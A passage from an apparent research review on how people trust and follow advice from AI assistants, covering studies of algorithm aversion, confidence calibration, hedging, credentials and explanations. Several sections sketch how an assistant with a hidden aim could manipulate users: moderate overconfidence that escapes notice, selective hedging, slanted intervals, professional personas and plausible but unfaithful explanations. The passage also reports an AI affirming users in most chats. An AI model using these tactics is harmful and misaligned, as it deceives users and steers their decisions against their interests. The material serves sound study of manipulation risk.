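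People were about as averse to AI when one condition failed as when both did. In an analysis that leaves out eight extreme results, Qin and colleagues found an average effect of −0.43 where AI seemed capable but the task was personal, −0.47 where the task was impersonal but AI seemed less capable, and −0.36 where AI fell short on both. Results also varied widely within each group. Even where both conditions held, they would expect 80% of true effects to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so a new study could easily find slight aversion.

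The framework does not easily explain some individual results. Logg and colleagues' participants gave the algorithm more weight even when predicting romantic attraction, which seems a very personal subject. But they were making predictions about strangers, and might have felt differently about their own love lives. Qin and colleagues relied on coders to rate how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was, so the ratings may not match what participants thought at the time.

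A second synthesis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), found a slight aversion to AI overall, with an average d of −0.21 across 440 effects from 76,142 people over two decades. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management, and more negative towards robots than towards AI assistants or plain algorithms. Qin and colleagues, by contrast, found stronger appreciation for robots, so the effect of giving an AI a body is unsettled, though this matters little for chat assistants, which have no body.

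Zehnle and colleagues found that the aversion has faded to close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgments of competence and performance. Qin and colleagues' framework would predict this as AI improves, because more tasks would meet its first condition. Qin and colleagues' own data could show little of this decline because the articles they pooled date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chat assistant. Zehnle and colleagues also found smaller effects in more realistic studies, so some of the measured aversion may have come from artificial study conditions.

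Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, so people may speak more highly of AI than their use of its advice suggests. Some experiments with language models show this gap much more clearly because they ask people what they think of an AI advisor and also measure how they use its advice.

### Trust, reported use and behaviour with language models

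*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour directly. In the study, 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their allocation. Their final choice affected a small cash bonus through simulated investment returns.

Each person received one of two fixed recommendations, both written by OpenAI models. The aggressive one put 50% of the balance into two risky products, and the conservative one put 10% into the same two. The researchers placed each participant's final portfolio on a scale from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one). After adjusting for where they started, the two groups ended up 0.37 apart on average, meaning that about 37% of the difference between the recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios.

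About 81% of people changed their allocation, and 95% of those moved towards the AI's recommendation, covering about half the distance. Overconfidence probably kept some from moving further. About 27% believed their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only about 3%.

The 37% pass-through is close to the 39% average weight in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis of advice-taking, though the two measures aren't identical. Choi and colleagues had no group with a human advisor, so their experiment can't show whether the AI label raised or lowered the figure. If pass-through for the two risky products matched the 37% average, switching from the conservative to the aggressive recommendation would move about 15% of people's balances into them. A provider that earned higher fees on those products would profit even though most customers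 kept much of their original plan.

People often report following AI advice on personal matters. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Most of them talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the model's advice.

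But 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the personal conversations added only about 16 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues did not check what people had actually done, and they warn about inaccurate memory and the wish to give a good impression. Some people may have remembered ordinary plans as advice they had taken, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

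Even so, people did not appear to become more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following advice that the researchers' software rated as high or very high in stakes, as did 62% of those who had described their problem as very severe. Giving the model access to personal details raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Qin and colleagues' framework would predict aversion to AI advice on these subjects, but these results do not refute it, because there was no human advisor for comparison and people might have followed a human even more.

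Following the advice brought no lasting benefit over chatting about hobbies, as the control group did. People who discussed personal matters felt slightly worse than the control group immediately afterwards, and there was no difference at the follow-up. Participants who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being, but this was also true in the control group. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Willingness to follow an AI's advice is therefore poor evidence that the advice helps.

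*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared trust and behaviour in the same people. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winners' decisions. Before deciding, some discussed the split in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors.

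Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisors (d = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91). Both effects are more than three times as large as the appreciation of AI that Qin and colleagues found under favourable conditions. But the differences in average donations were not statistically significant. Participants gave £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

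The experiment can't rule out a modest effect, because the reported statistics are compatible with people giving anything from about £1 more to £10 less after talking to the AI than after no conversation. Still, a very large difference in trust produced no clear difference in how much people gave.

The transcripts suggest that people had little reason to act differently with an AI advisor because it recommended much the same thing as human advisors did. When the advisors recommended an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly what to donate, without a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation it seems to have adapted to the user, and it affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisors.

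The donations therefore show that trust alone does not push people in any particular direction, but not that trust in AI is harmless. To learn whether a trusted AI can influence people more than a less trusted person can, researchers need advisors that try to steer people toward a particular choice. In one such comparison, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants relied on AI advisors 83% of the time and on human advisors 65% of the time.

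### What the AI label is worth to an exploiting advisor

An AI advisor may be influential because of what people believe about AI or because of what it writes. Logg and colleagues kept the advice constant to isolate the effect of people's beliefs. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisors wrote 64.5. The AI also gave reasons far more often. Much of the extra trust in the AI may be a response to this effort, and a person who wrote as much and gave reasons as often might have earned it too.

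The AI label helps an exploitative advisor most on impersonal questions with a factual answer, when the user is not an expert and has not seen the AI make mistakes. In the earlier example, an advisor wants a buyer to pay 130 instead of 100. Logg and colleagues found in their first experiment that people gave human advice a weight of 0.30 and an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45. At those weights, the advisor would have to recommend 200 if labeled as human, but only 167 if labeled as an algorithm. The smaller exaggeration is harder to notice.

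This advantage may be small or absent when the alternative is a human expert, such as the doctor in the study that Logg and colleagues cite. It may not always hold against other human advisors either. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes growing evidence that people use AI and human advice to the same extent.

In some settings, an AI advisor would do better if its advice carried a different label. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people rated the same AI-written advice more highly with an expert label than with no label (d = 0.47). A related experiment, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), suggests that such labels work mainly by changing how much people think the source knows.

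A seller may gain by hiding that its advisor is a machine. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues in which a chatbot sold as much as professional salespeople, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a chatbot. The study predates today's assistants, and people may have become more comfortable buying from a machine since then.

The AI label is least useful with people who trust their own expertise, people who have just watched the AI fail, and people who want their case treated as unique. An assistant can still influence them by learning the details of their case, answering every objection and being available at any hour. Users who would say they prefer a human may follow its advice anyway, and surveys of trust in AI would miss this influence. Trust ratings can also be misleading in the other direction. Those collected by Maier and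 colleagues would have suggested an effect on donations that the study did not find.

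## How an advisor's confidence changes its influence

An advisor who sounds sure usually has more influence than one who sounds doubtful. That is reasonable if advisors sound surer when they are more likely to be right. But an advisor can easily sound sure even when it is wrong, so people can be misled if they can't tell when its confidence is justified.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident an advisor sounds and how often it is right. Suppose an advisor says it is 90% sure of 50 answers and 60% sure of another 50. If it is calibrated, it gets 45 of the first group right and 30 of the second. If it gets only 35 of the first group right, it is overconfident on that group by 20 percentage points.

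An advisor can be calibrated and still not help people decide which answers to check. A second advisor might also get 75 of the 100 questions right but say it is 75% sure every time. Researchers measure this kind of help with the AUC (area under the curve), which is how often a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.7 for the first advisor when calibrated and 0.5 for the second, which is no better than chance.

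### Two accounts of why confidence persuades

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) proposed that people use a confidence heuristic: they assume that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident, and the students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

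The rival account is that people trust confidence only until they can see how well it matches accuracy. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, had people choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Which witness people believed depended on whether the witness had been confident only when right, not on confidence or accuracy alone. In a related 2007 study by Tenney and colleagues, a mistake badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less harm to an unsure witness's.

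When people know nothing about an advisor's accuracy, both accounts predict that a confident advisor will have more influence than an unsure one. They differ on what happens once people can see the advisor's errors.

People have good reason to start by trusting confidence. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) had pairs of people identify a target together and paid both for getting it right. Only one person in each pair had strong evidence. That person tended to be more confident, which helped persuade the other, so both chose better. This worked about as well through instant messages as face to face, which suggests that people convey confidence mainly through words. A chat assistant can therefore use this cue too.

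Pulford and colleagues say the confidence heuristic applies only between people with common interests. They expect that a used-car dealer's confident claim that a car will last five more years won't sway a customer, because the dealer obviously wants something different. Users of an AI assistant don't get that warning if the assistant's aim is hidden.

### Guessing weights from photographs

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested both accounts by varying an advisor's confidence and accuracy separately. In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. They assigned probabilities to ten-pound bands, saw which band an advisor had chosen and how confident the advisor claimed to be, and then revised their estimates. The researchers told them the advisor had seen full-body photographs. More accurate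 answers improved participants' chances of winning a $100 prize.

Each participant had one fictional advisor, who was either confident or hesitant and either accurate or inaccurate. Confident advisors claimed to be 95% sure on average, and hesitant ones 30%. Accurate advisors chose the right band for each of the first five photographs, while inaccurate ones missed each by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five answers. For the last five photographs, all advisors gave correct advice without stating their confidence, and participants got no feedback.

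Participants then rated their advisor's credibility from 1 to 5:

| Advisor | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Inaccurate | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped accurate advisors and hurt inaccurate ones, as the calibration account predicts, but it had no clear effect on how far people moved towards the advice. People gave accurate advisors a weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, and the difference in weight between confident and hesitant advisors could have been due to chance. Sah and colleagues counted moves away from the advice as moves towards it when calculating these weights, which may make the inaccurate advisors look more influential than they were.

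The second study varied how easily people could check the advisor. It had 377 participants and used five photographs. One group received free feedback on the advisor's accuracy, one received none, and one could buy it for each photograph at the price of one lottery ticket, when a photograph could earn them at most two. The average weights were:

| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisor | Hesitant advisor |
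|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| One ticket each time | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, accuracy strongly affected how much weight people gave advice, while the effect of confidence was again too small to distinguish from chance. Without feedback, people adopted confident advice almost entirely, whether it was right or wrong. When feedback cost a ticket, confidence again made a clear difference, especially among people who never bought feedback. They gave confident advisors twice the weight they gave hesitant ones (0.83 against 0.42). Those who bought feedback gave both about the same weight, although they may have been more careful to begin with.

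People who received no feedback moved just as far towards the confident, accurate advisor's advice as people who could see that it was right, even though they rated the advisor less credible (3.54 versus 4.41).

Participants also bought less feedback on confident advisors. Out of five opportunities, they bought it an average of 0.63 times when the advisor was confident and 1.58 times when it was hesitant. The advisor's accuracy did not affect how often they bought it.

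Checking confident advisors less would be sensible if their confidence were calibrated. An advisor that is right 95% of the time will be wrong in only one check in twenty, so checking it teaches people little. But an advisor that exaggerates its confidence gains influence and also gets less scrutiny, which helps keep the exaggeration hidden. Checking an AI assistant usually takes time rather than money, because the user has to open a source or search for another one. Sah and colleagues' participants decided whether to pay for a check before they saw the next piece of advice, so they were responding to how confident the advisor usually sounded. The study therefore can't show whether people also skip checks on the confident answers of an advisor that is sometimes hesitant.

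The students in Price and Stone's experiments may have preferred the overconfident advisor, even though they could see the results, partly because keeping score took effort. Sah and colleagues point out that the students had no money at stake, so they may not have bothered. The two advisors also always predicted the same direction, and the overconfident one only added 15 percentage points, for example by saying 80% instead of 65%. A gap that small is hard to notice. If an advisor claims 80% and is right 65% of the time, someone would need to score roughly 50 forecasts to have a good chance of showing that it is overconfident. An exploitative advisor may therefore be less likely to be caught if it exaggerates moderately than if it always claims to be certain.

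### Which kinds of uncertainty people accept

Advisors can admit uncertainty without always losing influence, as Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, which reports 12 studies with 17,615 people. Participants mostly predicted the results of sports matches, such as the total points in an American football game. They then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points, while others also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

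In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice at least slightly more often when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The result did not depend on the width of the interval, the quality of the advice or whether people knew the advisor's past performance. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may not believe an advisor who claims to know exactly what will happen. An interval also lets people test their own guess, and those whose guess falls outside it may feel they should defer to the advisor.

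Here, people accepted uncertainty about the event from an advisor who still gave a definite best guess and attached a high probability to a range around it. Sah and colleagues' hesitant advisors instead named a narrow band and said it was probably wrong. The two kinds of statement can express the same belief. If an advisor's errors follow a bell curve, being 30% sure that someone weighs 160–169 pounds is about the same as being 75% sure that they weigh 150–180, but the second version sounds much more competent.

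An advisor with a hidden aim could also use intervals to make a slanted figure more persuasive. In the earlier example, a buyer thinks something is worth 100 and the advisor wants them to pay 130. A range of 115 to 145 would look candid while implying that the buyer's estimate is unreasonably low. Gaertig and Simmons took their intervals from real data, so their studies don't show how well a dishonest interval would work.

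### Confident wording in language models

Language models express confidence mostly through wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed people difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". The participants, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. When the opening expressed strong certainty, they relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

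The researchers also prompted models to use such phrases when answering exam questions. Of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English and 15% in Japanese. Multiplying these error rates by how often people relied on such wording gives an estimated 7.5% risk of relying on a wrong answer in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The estimates are rough because the error and reliance rates come from different questions and the calculation assumes people rely on right and wrong answers equally often.

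GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but this did not make Japanese speakers safer, because they were also more willing to rely on hedged answers. Rathi and colleagues also report that people tend to rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is", even more than on emphatic ones. An assistant can therefore seem confident just by leaving out a hedge.

Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. They compared these judgments with the model's internal probabilities for its answers, which users don't normally see. The internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, so they did not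 get most of this information.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, which ranged from about nine words for a bare statement to around 100 for explanations in some versions. But the longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

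In this experiment, an instruction in the prompt determined how certain the models sounded, regardless of their internal probabilities. A company could use the same kind of instruction to make its assistant sound sure. Users may also raise a model's stated confidence without meaning to. In tests of three small open models, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that cues about attitude in the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its connection with the models' internal probabilities.

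### How well current models' confidence matches their accuracy

The best recent models can be well calibrated when asked to state their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that were almost impossible to answer, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875.

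Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and the one human tester scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Good calibration on one test may not carry over to another. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) found that on chemistry questions, Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time with an average confidence of 83.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence stayed close to the maximum.

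Users would struggle to compare models by their stated confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported about 98% confidence on average in a quiz on reading charts, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time but reported only 89% confidence, so a user who went by confidence would have preferred Gemini to the more accurate Claude.

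AI models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions, where people most need help. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that 11 somewhat older models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but were underconfident on easy tests. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose open mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. It gave itself an average chance of 62% on the 87 valid problems and solved nine of them, or 10%. This selection method probably exaggerated the gap, because it favoured problems where the model had overestimated its chances. The ratings still partly distinguished the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUC of 0.71.

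A model that knows more facts is also not necessarily better at judging when to hold back. On a factual recall test by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers (68%), but Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score, which also accounts for wrong answers.

Most users never ask for a percentage, so the wording of ordinary answers matters more, but it is much less informative than a percentage. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so someone who checked only the hedged answers would miss three-quarters of the errors. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56).

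Language models' hedging words don't have stable meanings. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated each model's internal confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how often its answers conflicted. Different hedges corresponded to very similar levels of internal confidence, and the level for a given phrase changed between tasks.

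Part of the difficulty is choosing the words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, most of them small, the results of a simulated prediction and asked them to choose a phrase such as "very likely" or "highly uncertain". The models usually chose the same phrase each time, but their choices didn't reliably follow the size of the numbers. Giving them the relevant summary figures didn't solve the problem.

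An assistant can fail in any of these ways without having a hidden aim. But if honest assistants hedge this erratically, a dishonest pattern of hedging will be hard to tell from ordinary noise.

### Steering by confidence alone

An assistant could influence a choice by expressing doubt about only some of its claims, even if every claim is true and it has equally good evidence for each. It could state the strengths of the option it favours plainly and hedge on its weaknesses, then do the reverse for the alternative.

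Suppose a buyer thinks two used cars are worth £5,000 each. Each has a new engine that adds £1,000 to its value and rust that takes £1,000 off, so they are still worth the same. The assistant reports all of this, but sounds sure about the first car's engine and the second car's rust, and unsure about the other two facts. If the buyer gives confident claims a weight of 0.93 and hesitant ones 0.60, as Sah and colleagues' participants did without feedback, the results are:

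| | Engine | Rust | Buyer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car | +£930 | −£600 | £5,330 |
| Second car | +£600 | −£930 | £4,670 |

The buyer now thinks that the first car is worth £660 more. That figure is only illustrative, because Sah and colleagues' advisors were either consistently confident or consistently hesitant, and ordinary hedges may be milder than a stated confidence of 30%. But this would still count as manipulation by the rough test given earlier, because a buyer who learned that the assistant was equally sure of all four facts would have no reason to prefer the first car.

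There is some direct evidence that selective hedges can change which advice people accept. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges only to an AI's wrong contributions to a joint task. People's acceptance of those contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. The researchers placed the hedges to help people, but an assistant could also hedge selectively to steer people away from a good option.

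It is less clear whether hedging on one answer makes the others more believable. When the AI in that study placed its own hedges, acceptance of the errors it failed to hedge rose only slightly, from 56% to 62%. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that declining to answer some questions did not make an AI seem more confident in its definite answers to others. Selective hedging may therefore work mainly by making the hedged options less believable.

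Showing uncertainty can also discourage people from checking an AI's answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of marking uncertainty in a model's answers. When the markings showed uncertainty about the relations within an answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, but they did not agree with the AI more often. They may have treated the markings as a substitute for checking. If so, an assistant that chose where to place the markings could influence where people looked for errors.

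An AI advisor can also exploit vague questions. If someone asks for the best pension fund without saying when they will retire, the advisor can assume whichever date favours a particular fund and answer without hedging. Models already make assumptions like this without any hidden aim. In *Wrong with Confidence*, when models attempted to answer questions that left out something essential, they stated their assumption or noted the missing context in only 5.7% of their answers.

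An investigator could detect selective confidence only by comparing how the assistant words equally well-supported claims about different products. Checking the facts in a single reply would not reveal it, because the facts are correct. If the assistant hedged on 11% of claims about one product and 25% of claims about its rival, the investigator would need about 120 claims about each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Someone choosing between two cars would see only a handful of claims.

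## How titles, credentials and explanations change influence

A patient can rarely test whether a diagnosis is right, but can see that the person giving it is a doctor. When people can't check advice, they often check the advisor for signs of expertise, such as a title, a technical vocabulary or a well-argued answer. This works if experts show these signs more often than non-experts. Checking the advisor also fits the earlier finding that people move their judgments further towards advice from advisors described as high in quality.

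### Signs that are costly to fake

A sign of expertise is informative only if incompetent advisors find it harder to produce than competent ones do. Suppose half the advisors in a field are competent, and that 90% of the competent ones and 10% of the others can get a licence. Someone who picks a licensed advisor has a 90% chance of getting a competent one (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05)). If every advisor could get a licence, the chance would fall to 50%, the same as picking at random.

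A licence is hard to fake because its holder has to pass exams and can lose it for misconduct, and an audited record is hard to fake because an outsider has compared the advice with the results. But a language model can produce technical terms, citations, a professional persona and fluent reasons just as easily for bad advice as for good. Claiming to have a licence is also easy, so the claim is weak evidence unless people can look up the licence in a register. Even a real licence is better evidence of competence than of goodwill, since a licensed financial adviser may still earn commission.

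Patients seem to value some of the signs that are riskier to fake. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* found that accuracy figures, stated limitations, regulatory approval and clinicians' recommendations helped patients trust medical AI. Regulators and clinicians risk their reputations when they endorse a poor product. A developer that publishes its own accuracy figure risks much less unless somebody else repeats the test.

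Citations are easy to produce, and readers can check them but seldom do. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a website ten questions each and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, these were links to relevant pages that a search engine had found after ChatGPT wrote the answer. Others got links taken at random from other people's questions.

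Citations raised trust even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (just under 10%). They reported less trust in the answers they checked, but this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it.

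### AI advice compared with professionals' advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people in the UK answers to 18 legal questions, half from ChatGPT and half from lawyers. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Only half of the participants knew who had written each answer.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which GPT-3, an early language model, answered questions from a telemedicine website. Four physicians graded the AI's answers for accuracy. About 100 people then rated a mix of AI and doctors' answers without knowing which were which.

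Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, instead told all 1,502 of their US participants where the advice supposedly came from. The stated source was a registered nurse, ChatGPT or an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. The average ratings from the three studies were:

| Advice and measure | Source given? | AI | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, willingness to act (1–9) | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
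| Legal, willingness to act (1–9) | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Medical, trust, accurate AI answers (1–5) | No | 4.26 | 3.85 |
| Medical, trust, low-accuracy AI answers (1–5) | No | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Medical, credibility, ChatGPT or nurse (1–5) | Yes | 3.21 | 3.53 |

The differences for legal advice with a named source and for low-accuracy medical answers could be due to chance. Schneiders and colleagues repeated the hidden-source test with 78 new people, who again preferred the AI's answers (7.08 against 6.82).

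Readers seem to like how AI models write, and Shekar and colleagues' participants found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors'. But readers also give credit for a human professional's title. The AI does as well as the professional or better when readers don't know the source, though its advantage shrinks or reverses when they do. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes a similar pattern in other medical research, where people tend to prefer physicians' advice to AI advice, with mixed results when an AI assists a physician.

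Schneiders and colleagues did not have the answers graded, so people who preferred the AI's may have been right. But one of their examples shows how hard it is for a layperson to tell which answer is better. A questioner asked about a traffic law and apparently got its name wrong. ChatGPT repeated the name and explained what the law prohibited, while the lawyer worked out which Act the questioner probably meant. Both answers sound competent to someone who doesn't know the law.

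The medical grades are also open to doubt. In a side test, physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated them lower than doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know rated the two about the same. The original graders knew which answers came from an AI, so they may have graded some of the "low-accuracy" answers too harshly.

### Professional labels, personas and style

An assistant that posed as a professional could benefit from both its fluent writing and the human title. Shekar and colleagues tested this by randomly labeling answers. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labeled as written by a doctor than when they were labeled as written by an AI. The doctor label made no clear difference to trust in low-accuracy AI answers, although people in the earlier test had trusted those about as much as real doctors' answers even without a label.

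A professional persona that is openly artificial seems to add much less. Landrum and colleagues expected the AI nurse to seem more expert than ChatGPT, but people rated its advice no more credible (3.13 against 3.21) and were no more inclined to say the patient should follow it. Each participant saw only one source and could not compare the two, and many may already have thought ChatGPT competent in medicine. The persona may still appeal to some users, since people who were more sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. That correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT.

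A professional style can also make people rate advice more highly when no title is attached. For *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, researchers had ChatGPT write advice for eight financial decisions. They then rewrote it in the style of a certified financial planner and of an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. The 92 participants who saw no labels rated the planner style above the AI style on eight of ten measures. The largest difference was in how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation (d = 0.60).

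The planner style's advantage in stated willingness to rely on the advice was smaller (d = 0.23) among all 285 participants, including those who saw true or false labels. Correct labels added little to the effect of style, so removing a false title would not remove the influence of sounding like a professional. An exploratory analysis suggests that people noticed differences in style most when the advice was labeled "AI" and less when it was labeled "Expert". They may read an expert's advice less critically, but the study was not designed to test that.

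A trusted title does not necessarily overcome people's doubts about surprising advice. Landrum and colleagues gave some participants advice that most people would expect, and others accurate but counterintuitive advice, such as treating acid reflux when chest discomfort was unlikely to be a heart attack. Counterintuitive advice got an average credibility rating of 3.12, compared with 3.46 for intuitive advice. This gap was about as large as the one between the nurse's and ChatGPT's ratings, and the nurse's title did not clearly reduce it. The gap was also wider for chest pain (0.48) than for a question about diet (0.20), so people were more reluctant to accept surprising advice on the more serious question. Advisors will usually have to give reasons if they want people to accept such advice.

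### Misleading explanations for wrong answers

An explanation can be convincing without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent, faithful if it reflects how the model decided, and useful if it helps people reach their goals. Suppose a shop's AI assistant recommends a laptop because the shop makes more money on it. A faithful explanation would mention the profit margin, but a plausible one could give only true facts about the battery life.

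Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied how far people trust wrong answers that come with plausible explanations. Each of 205 participants saw 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, business and mathematics, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main basis for their rating.

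People said they had relied on the explanation about 65% of the time. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be chance. When they said they had relied on what they already knew, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. They also trusted wrong answers about a point less on easy questions than on hard ones. The wrong explanations that people trusted most resembled ordinary expert writing, so users can't rely on an odd tone to spot them.

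These figures probably overstate the power of explanations. Participants chose the basis for each rating after seeing the answer, and those who recognised an error would probably have said they were using their own knowledge, leaving mostly people who couldn't spot the error in the group that relied on explanations. The researchers had also discarded the least convincing explanations. The study does show that people without relevant knowledge could not use the explanations to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it can't show how much trust the explanations added, because no participant saw a wrong answer without one.

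### Neutral, persuasive and extreme explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison group, people who saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. The study's 320 participants predicted either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. The other groups also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person made 20 decisions and learned the right answer after each one.

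People did not follow the AI more as its explanations became more persuasive, and the type of explanation had no clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance on the AI and therefore mistakes. People given a neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than those shown only its prediction (a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations), but people given an extremely persuasive explanation did not. They may have found the exaggerated language off-putting, and they took longer to decide after reading it. The type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI.

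The extra reliance did little to improve accuracy because people followed wrong predictions more often as well as right ones. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow it five percentage points more often in every case. They gain 3.5 points of accuracy from the cases where it is right (0.7 × 5) and lose 1.5 from the cases where it is wrong (0.3 × 5). The net gain of two points would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size. GPT-4o was arguing for its own predictions in good faith. If an assistant gave reasons only when it was steering people towards a wrong answer, the extra reliance would only make them less accurate.

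### When reasons help people check

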